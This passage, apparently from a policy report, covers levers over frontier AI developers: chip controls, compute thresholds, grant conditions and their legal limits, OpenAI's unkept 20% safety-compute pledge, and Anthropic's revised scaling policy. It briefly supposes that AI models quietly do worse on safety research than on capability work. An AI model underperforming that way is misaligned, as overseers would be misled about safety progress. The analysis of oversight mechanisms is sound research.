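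Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is already behind schedule on its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release in November, though the rule is not the only cause. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Distillation also lets developers do more with fewer chips, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that its wider use could undercut the chip controls.

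Z.AI also adapted its designs, releasing GLM-5.4 on November 23. The model was built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI said that a new design let it match models about three times as large. The Business Times reported that some data-centre operators in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. If they succeed, they will lose little revenue by refusing Chinese customers, whereas the aid managers had no other use for the money they had committed.

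The earlier model of compliance helps explain why these controls affect developers despite so many leaks. Domestic chips are a weak outside option. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese chips also come with less reliable software, so developers will probably prefer Western ones when they can get them. The November rule works mainly by making the best remaining option, rented Nvidia chips, harder to get.

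### What falling costs do to a fixed threshold

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of running an AI model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The rate of decline varies with the test and slows with time since a level of performance was first reached. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

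Suppose a funder requires a safety test for any project that spends more than $100,000 on running AI. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, a project that costs just over $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 next year and $600 the year after. The funder would no longer require the test, even though the system could do everything it did before.

Thresholds based on training operations have a similar problem, though it probably develops more slowly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. A fixed threshold would still catch the largest new runs, which suits a rule aimed at whoever is furthest ahead, but it would miss later models that used less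 compute to reach the abilities that prompted the rule.

Those abilities may soon not require a data centre. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A gate on large computing clusters therefore seems more likely to delay the spread of any particular ability than to prevent it.

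Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with training methods that need less computing power, but it would also cover more harmless projects. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to change the 10²⁵ figure and to apply the same duties to a smaller model with comparable capabilities. The second power depends on evidence of what the model can do, which usually comes after training, when the developer no longer needs the chips a gatekeeper could have withheld.

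## How much AI developers depend on public money, and what the law lets a funder demand

Chip controls work partly because a developer has few other places to get advanced chips. Public money is much easier to replace, at least for the largest developers, because customers and investors can supply far more money than public funders do.

### Public and private money compared

Federal bodies requested $3.1 billion for AI research and development in the 2024 fiscal year, according to *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence* (Petersen, 2026). NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, explains that the official accounts track only non-defence research but include projects in which AI is a secondary concern. The National Science Foundation requested $655 million for AI in 2026, according to its budget figures. The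 White House's science adviser has pledged $5 billion to promote AI in science, Scientific American reports, while overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The total, about $740 billion, is nearly 240 times the federal research request. The comparison is rough because the years differ and some of the private money pays for things like Amazon's warehouses. But even if the government spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be less than 1% of the four companies' planned spending.

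Government contracts are also small compared with a frontier developer's other income. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years when it refused the Pentagon's terms. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in that much about every 26 hours, based on the quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Government agencies provide less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to the prospectus, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). One percent at the third-quarter pace would still be about $670 million a year, but the company could afford to lose it. It had $131 billion on hand in October. Investors then bought about $81 billion of its shares in the November offering, according to the Associated Press, though some of that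 money may have gone to existing shareholders who were selling.

SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026, depends on the government much more. A fifth of its $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about $3.7 billion, came from US agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The AI arm lost $1.2 billion, Semafor reports, so it probably relies on money from the rest of the company. In principle, the government could press SpaceX on AI safety by threatening its launch contracts, but the threat wouldn't be very credible because the government would have trouble replacing the company. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions in 2025 and all five US cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station.

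### Recipients that can't easily walk away

Universities are in a much weaker position. The National Science Foundation makes roughly 8,300 awards a year across some 3,000 institutions, according to *FAS Comment RE*, the Federation of American Scientists' response to proposed changes to the federal grant rules. Researchers hire staff and enrol graduate students on the assumption that a multi-year award will continue. The University of California had roughly $1 billion in grants at stake in one dispute with the Trump administration, according to LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

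States have even more to lose, as in a 2026 case where new conditions on farm, food and nutrition grants put $74 billion a year at risk. Many defence contractors have one main customer, and a small AI firm that depends on research grants may have no investor ready to replace them. These recipients would probably accept a costly safety condition, but few of them train the most capable models.

States and universities do buy and use such models, which gives a funder an indirect route to the developers. A federal agency could require a state to use only chatbots that have passed an outside test, and the state could then write that into its contract with the vendor. A large developer might not go to that trouble for a single state, but it could for all the states and universities together. This would work best for the product the state is buying, and would do little about a model the developer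 keeps for its own research.

### Permission is harder to replace

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce placed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. The government's action interrupted sales of the models even though the government supplied less than 1% of the company's revenue.

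David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that he expected more such standoffs and that they would discourage research. He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions. A safety regulator might welcome some hesitation. But a developer that doesn't know what would trigger or lift an order can do little except delay or lobby, whereas a published test would show it what to fix.

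Developers also depend on data centres, which need land, electricity and building permits. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it held. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres on terms that included evaluating the national security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July, before anyone had built on the land. His replacement order offered faster permits and financial support, including loans and loan guarantees, and dropped the model evaluations.

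A loan guarantee could be valuable even to a rich developer, because it lowers the interest on very large debts. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for chips, then backed away from the idea after criticism, and the chief executive said the company did not want one. The AI Now Institute's *Condition Future Federal Investment in AI on Guarantees for the Public* argues that Congress can attach enforceable conditions to all federal investment in AI firms. Such conditions would cover more of what developers want than conditions on research grants alone. A developer could still build on private land with private loans, though it would need local permits and a grid connection wherever it built.

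In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to block its corporate restructuring. In return, it agreed to keep a safety committee with the power to halt the release of a model. No grant program has obtained anything comparable from a frontier developer, although the agreement matters only if the committee is willing to use that power.

### Investors, lenders and insurers

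Private funders could in theory demand more than the government, because they supply most of the money and aren't bound by constitutional limits on public spending. The same OpenAI restructuring shows that they can set a serious condition. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in the company, but the total would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI met the deadline, but it also had its own reasons to restructure, so the deadline wasn't the only cause. The condition concerned investors' rights rather than safety.

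No investor, lender or insurer appears to have publicly withheld money from a frontier developer for failing a safety condition. Competition among investors is probably the main reason. An investor that insists on an expensive test can lose the deal to one that doesn't, and the developer still gets the money.

Investors also lose leverage once they have paid. The strategic partners that hold much of Anthropic's special Class N stock have no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust of financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board. At SpaceX, Elon Musk controls 85% of the vote, Semafor reports. These arrangements protect leaders, whether safety-minded or reckless, from shareholders who want faster releases or more caution. Mowshowitz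 thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the company may have expected investors to see safety spending as a drawback.

Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents because they pay for them. In 2025, some US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An exclusion isn't a gate, because the customer can't regain coverage by passing a test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, comes closer to a gate by combining insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard. This could influence firms whose customers require insurance. But a developer with more than $100 billion in cash can cover most ordinary losses itself, and no private insurer could pay for a catastrophe.

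Lenders mostly care about getting repaid, but the June export restrictions gave them a reason to care about safety too. A bank that has lent against a data centre might want evidence that the government won't suddenly stop the main tenant from selling its model. Because the bank would be protecting itself against regulatory action, its demands would be only as strict as it expected the regulators to be.

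### The constitutional limits

US law limits what a public funder can demand, even from a recipient that badly needs the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026) lists four limits on conditions attached to federal grants: the government must give clear notice of the condition, and the condition must relate to the federal interest in the program, must not be coercive, and must not violate another part of the Constitution, such as the right to free speech.

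The Supreme Court applied these rules in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) and upheld a drinking-age condition on federal highway money. It allowed the condition because safe travel was one of the purposes of the money, and because a state that refused would lose only 5% of certain highway funds, which left it a real choice.

The Court reached the opposite result in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had expanded Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and a state that refused to take part risked losing all its existing Medicaid money, which was more than a tenth of an average state's budget. The Court called the threat "a gun to the head" and ruled that Congress could withhold only the new money.

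In the earlier model of compliance, a threat works better the more a recipient would lose by refusing. But under the two cases, a larger loss also makes a court more likely to call the threat coercive. A safety funder has more freedom with new money, since a state that turns down a new grant keeps its existing funding. The Court developed the coercion rule to protect states, so a company would probably need a different argument.

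Free speech law could limit what a funder can demand. The Alliance for Open Society International (AOSI) and other organisations that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad challenged a requirement from Congress that recipients adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government may decide what message its own program promotes but can't use the money to control what recipients say outside it. By that reasoning, an agency could require a laboratory to publish test results for the model it funds, but not to declare support for a pause in AI development. A requirement to publish a safety policy covering all of a company's models would fall between these two examples, and courts might disagree about it.

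### How courts treated new conditions in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration attached many new conditions to existing grants, mostly about immigration, gender, and diversity programs. None of the main court cases over these conditions concerned AI safety, but the rulings indicate what an agency would have to do to defend an AI safety condition.

The most detailed ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *County of King v. Turner*, decided on August 25, 2026. The federal housing and transport departments had told 31 cities, counties and local agencies to accept new terms or lose grants already awarded to them. The court held that an agency can impose only the conditions that Congress has authorised. The housing department relied on a clause that let it set terms for running a homelessness program in an "effective and efficient manner". The judges read this clause as covering terms that help the program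 achieve its aims, but not terms that promote the President's views on unrelated subjects. They let the departments require funded programs to obey anti-discrimination law, but did not let them require recipients to certify that everything else they do obeys it too. Judge Bumatay dissented in part and would have let most of the other conditions stand. The ruling was preliminary, so the local governments had shown only that they were likely to win.

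Part of the decision affects the False Claims Act, the law that has made defence contractors pay for false security scores. A false statement counts under that law only if it is material, meaning it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. The departments wanted recipients to agree in advance that compliance was material, but the court said they had no power to demand this. An agency enforcing an AI safety condition through the act would therefore have to prove that compliance was material, which would be hard if it had routinely paid grantees who broke the condition.

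Other courts rejected conditions because they were unrelated to the grant. In the food and farm case, a judge asked how a rule about women's sports related to a program to eradicate invasive insects, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The government replied that any limit on how recipients use the money is related to the program, and the court disagreed. It also found the threatened loss of $74 billion too coercive and the conditions too vague, because states had to follow federal "policies" that nobody had identified. In a 2025 ruling quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a court objected to immigration conditions on money for disaster relief and dam safety. In September 2026 a judge stopped the federal emergency agency from withholding 20% of counterterrorism grants from places that refused to change their election rules, according to *Trump can’t hold terror funds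 ‘hostage’ to coerce election reforms* (Klasfeld, 2026).

A grant recipient can win its legal argument and still wait a long time for the money. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that those who want cancelled grants reinstated probably have to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes and generally can't issue injunctions. They can still challenge the underlying policy in an ordinary court, so one dispute may need two lawsuits. In August 2026 an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on grants but said that agencies can't be forced to pay them out (Guillén, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, 2026). On November 16, however, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case involving University of California researchers, which left in place the orders to restore their grants (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's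 bid to cut research grants*, 2026). Declining to hear the case didn't endorse the reasoning behind those orders.

### Do strict limits protect recipients or weaken safety conditions?

The proposed grant rules that Congress has put on hold until December 11 illustrate the case for strict limits most clearly. They would let an agency end a grant that no longer fits its priorities "as they exist at the time of the termination". Political appointees would also review each discretionary award before an agency issued it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that researchers can't plan around priorities that may change, and that some researchers would stop applying. It wants any such review to use published criteria, and any such termination to require written factual findings, 90 days' notice and a right to appeal. It also wants agencies to enforce AI conditions more strictly, which is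 consistent with its objections because a grantee can't meet a safety standard that officials don't disclose.

Supporters of stronger AI conditions can reply that these protections are too slow for the technology. An agency that funds a five-year project may discover a new danger in the second year, long before Congress passes a law about it. The rule against setting conditions outside the funded program is a bigger obstacle. A developer might use a grant for one small medical project while its most dangerous model is in another department, and the agency could probably set terms only for the medical project.

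Loosening the limits would create its own safety risks, since an administration that can add a safety test halfway through a grant can also remove one, or demand that a grantee remove safeguards the administration dislikes. And most of the failed grant conditions described earlier failed because agencies never wrote them down or never enforced them, though no court stopped the agencies from doing either.

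Suppose a federal agency, rather than a state, were paying for the chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The recent rulings suggest roughly how courts would treat some of the conditions the agency might set.

| Condition | Likely result in court |
|---|---|
| The chatbot must pass a published safety test before the second payment | Probably lawful if the grant statute allows terms that help the program work |
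| The company must follow "all federal AI policies" | Probably too vague |
| The company must test every model it sells | Probably beyond the agency's power unless Congress authorised it |
| The company must publicly support stricter AI laws | Probably a violation of free speech |

The first condition can also keep up with the technology to some extent. In *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts considered whether agencies could end grants because their priorities had changed since the award. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, the court thought a grantee can't knowingly accept a condition if the agency may later change the goals. The ruling still left agencies free to set new priorities for future grants and to end existing grants for non-compliance. So it would be risky for the agency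 to reserve the right to invent a new test whenever it liked. It would be safer to fix the standard at the start, at no more than five dangerous answers in 1,000, and to state in the grant agreement that an independent laboratory will write new questions each year.

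## Computing power promised to safety teams inside AI companies

A federal agency can probably set terms only for the project it pays for, but the leaders of an AI company can move any chip the company controls from one team to another. They regularly have to decide how to divide the chips, because chips are scarce and every team wants more. OpenAI's leaders reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more before the next review could ask for "flex" compute, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024).

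Safety research competes for a company's computing power with paying customers and with capability research, which may attract more customers later. Safety teams can seldom show comparable income. But their compute budget determines which experiments they can run. A method for supervising a small model may fail on a large one, so some experiments have to be run on large models, which is expensive.

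Gan compares two ways to give safety teams more compute: taking it from customers or taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare but makes customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's simulation, shifting compute from customers to safety, most of it early on, cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less pessimistic case. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. They show that the split could matter a great deal, but a company can't use them to choose its own split.

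### What OpenAI promised in 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at this research as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised that within four years it would put 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" into solving the problem.

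"Secured to date" limits the promise to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, although many people understood it as a fifth of all the compute the company would ever have. OpenAI didn't say whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not received, or how it would spread the compute over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

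Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and its total triples every year after that. This example is fairly realistic, since Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's whole compute, for comparison | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
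| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |
| 20% of the first year's amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of the first year's amount, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% of the first year's amount, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous reading gives safety research 40 times as much compute as the least generous ones. Under the last reading, safety research gets at most 1% of the company's compute in any year. The company could give it nothing for three years and then meet the whole 20-unit promise with about 0.7% of its fourth-year compute.

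Chips also differ in speed. If half of a company's chips are new and the other half are old and a third as fast, a team that gets 20% of the chips, all old, has only 10% of the computing power. A one-sentence promise with an amount, a unit and a yearly schedule would have prevented most of these problems.

### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, within a year of announcing it, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Senior managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips and for flex compute. The team of about 25 people still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly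 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Several believed Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he played no part in directing the team after that November. If they are right, the team's share of compute depended more on his influence than on the published number.

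Tech Brew reports that a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the Superalignment team's share at about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and he and the New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people. But the accounts are consistent, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. They are good evidence that the Superalignment team got little compute, but much weaker evidence about safety work by other teams at OpenAI.

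The pledge was a budget promise, not a funding gate, because nobody lost anything when the safety team got less computing power than promised. It would have been a gate if capability researchers had received their next quarterly budget only after Superalignment got its share. OpenAI's leaders made the promise, controlled the chips and decided what counted as keeping it. In the earlier model of compliance, w was effectively zero.

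### How OpenAI later described the promise

In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). They left out the words "secured to date", which made the commitment much larger than the one OpenAI had made. They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the commitment, so the company could answer yes without giving a number.

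Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over a "multi-year period" and had always meant it for safety work across the company rather than for one team. According to NDTV (2024), Altman then wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company". He too left out the date that limited the original promise.

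In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI offered the compute for a research problem, superintelligence alignment, and expected "many teams to contribute", which supports its point about the team. But "safety efforts", the term in its 2024 description, is a far broader category. In 2023, OpenAI had described Superalignment's work as additional to its existing work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Under the 2024 description, it could apparently count all of that work towards the 20%.

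The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it hasn't broken the literal promise. But the team that was supposed to do most of the basic research no longer exists, and compute that arrives in 2027 would come too late for the experiments the team wanted to run in 2023.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic has since published an estimate that safety work accounted for about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers a single week, and Anthropic decided for itself which work counted as safety. The 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers, so it can't be compared directly with the 1% to 2% reported for OpenAI's team.

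According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor this figure and others, with access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. This is true of total compute, but an auditor needs to understand the research to determine what the chips were used for.

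No other frontier developer appears to publish a comparable figure or a regular count of its safety staff. A staff count would also have problems, since 25 researchers without chips can do less than 10 with them.

A small percentage of compute spending can also be a large sum. By You's figures, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and the infrastructure around it from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, 1% of a year's spending is about $400 million, almost as much as the total for 2023. A safety team with a shrinking share may therefore have far more compute than it used to. Whether that is enough depends on how much harder the newer models are to make safe, which spending figures don't measure.

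### Proposals for a fixed minimum

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend a much larger share, at least a third of their AI research budgets, on safety and ethical use. If Anthropic's 6% of compute is a fair guide to its whole budget, the company would have to raise its safety share more than fivefold to reach a third.

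Other proposals tie the share to how capable the models are. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants companies to commit 25% of compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and more after that. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The analogy is loose because nuclear engineers can spend money on a thicker containment wall, but AI researchers don't yet know what would make a superhuman system safe. The trigger may also come late, since GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and, by ptd's rough conversion, a model at 205 could complete tasks more than 100 times as long as Astra can.

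A fixed share has a clear advantage over a fixed amount because it grows with the company. If total compute quadruples in a year, a safety budget that stays the same size loses three-quarters of its share. A fixed share would also protect a safety team from small cuts at every quarterly meeting. However, a company might commit to a share before it knows what safety research needs, and then waste chips on weak projects. Gan finds that committing early does little harm among the constant shares tested, unless safety work also advances capability.

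That exception matters because the two kinds of work often overlap. For example, developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which OpenAI's 2023 announcement lists among its alignment techniques. This training makes a model less likely to give harmful answers and more pleasant to use, which helps sell subscriptions.

A company could therefore reach a 20% target largely by relabelling existing work. Suppose it spends 6% of its compute on safety research, 4% on filters that block misuse and 10% on training its chatbot to follow instructions. If it calls all three "safety", it meets the target without running any new experiments. Monitoring could also count towards the target. When OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, it put the overhead of new safety monitoring at about 20% of compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin,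 2026). Filters and monitoring make products safer, but they are different from the research that the 2023 pledge described, and a single percentage doesn't show how much compute goes to each.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose capping capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety, which would reverse the incentive. Any work that improves capabilities would count towards the cap, even if it also improved safety. Companies would log every job their chips run, sort the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. They would also describe around 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classed as unrelated to capabilities, and an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it in a form that carries penalties for false statements, such as a financial filing. The False Claims Act similarly punishes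 contractors who lie about their security.

In their invented example, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of compute. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, and research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. In a separate summary, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They consider that too little on its own and would use the year to prepare stricter rules.

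A company close to the cap might drop safety projects that happen to make models more useful. The cap would also be hard to enforce. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% when companies are trying to cheat. That error is tolerable when the capped activity uses most of a company's compute. But if the 6% is a share of all compute, it exceeds the 4% that research unrelated to capabilities receives at the start of their example, so the same audit couldn't reliably enforce a small minimum for safety.

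### When the same compute buys less safety research

Even a perfect audit of chip hours would not measure how much useful research they produced, and this matters more as AI models do more of the research. For example, a model might complete 80 of 100 coding tasks for capability researchers but only 50 of 100 equally hard tasks for safety researchers, without anyone noticing the difference.

If that gap held for all of a company's research, and output grew in proportion to compute, a team with 20% of the compute would produce only as much as it should have produced with 12.5%, though the company's accounts would still show 20%. Both assumptions are crude, since people still direct much of the work and a gap on coding tasks might not appear in other kinds of research.

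A company could reduce this problem by rewarding results as well as spending. For instance, it could hold back part of the next quarter's capability budget until an outside team had reproduced a safety finding, or had tried and failed to get around a new safeguard. That would turn a promised share of computing power into a funding gate, and give capability researchers, who usually compete with the safety team for chips, a reason to want that team's work to succeed.

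## Rules that stop training or release inside AI companies

The leaders of an AI company can deny a research team permission to train or release a model, as well as the chips it needs. Frontier safety frameworks set out in advance when leaders would have to refuse permission. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause under such a framework, and OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models.

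### How a frontier safety framework works as a gate

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this as the ability either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

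The company then needs tests to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. The early policies that METR compared call for tests that bring out everything the model can do, typically during training, before release and after release. A weak test could miss a dangerous ability, and the company could then continue training or release the model without breaking its own rule.

If the model reaches the threshold, the company must have specified safeguards in place before continuing. Filters can block dangerous requests from customers, security controls can stop thieves from copying the model, and monitoring can catch the model doing something nobody asked for. Without the required safeguards, the company must stop the release, the training, or particular uses of the model by its own staff, depending on the rule. A rule that only stops release doesn't protect anyone from a model that causes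 harm during testing.

The people who make these decisions all work for the company or sit on its board. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses models and reports to company leaders and the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies as of 2025. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to the trust that can elect most of the board. At Google DeepMind, one or more internal councils review and approve a response plan.

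In the earlier model of compliance, a recipient could seek money or chips from someone else instead of complying. A research team inside a company can't avoid a rule by getting permission from a competitor, but the company's leaders can rewrite the rule.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the original design as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. The policy described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic didn't yet know what safeguards more powerful models would require.

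Anthropic also called the policy a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it would have to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how an exception to this commitment changed between versions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

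Under the second version, Anthropic could drop its promise if even one competitor was less careful. This clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

The policy did lead to stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 protections, which include access controls, security measures and classifiers. The classifiers are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was often unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, and in those cases it introduced the safeguards as a precaution.

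Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, though a developer worried about biological weapons might have built them anyway. But the classifiers changed the product, which is more than compliance on paper, and some other developers later added similar ones. Anthropic says the cost to its operations was reasonable, and C, the cost of real compliance, was evidently small compared with the income from selling the model.

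The higher levels would have cost far more. Anthropic cites a RAND report on preventing model theft that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company that can't meet its own condition at any price has to stop, break the rule or change it. Anthropic changed its rule on February 24, 2026, before its models had reached the higher levels.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

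Anthropic's main argument against pausing while others carry on is that less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Every developer can believe the same about itself, and if they all do, none will stop first.

A second argument is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from being honest, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Federal agencies had a similar incentive to reclassify their high-impact AI systems when the testing deadline arrived.

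Anthropic also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't establish that the risk is high, because answering questions is different from making a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

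The new version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its level 3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. Protection against theft by hostile states became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

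Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a published roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company decided to continue. An independent reviewer has to examine the report only if the model meets the very high bar for "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version.

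The rewrite also changed a threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The new policy sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. A model that replaced junior researchers without doubling the pace of research would no longer meet it. Weapons programs used to avoid breaches in much the same way, by revising the baseline.

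### GovAI's assessment

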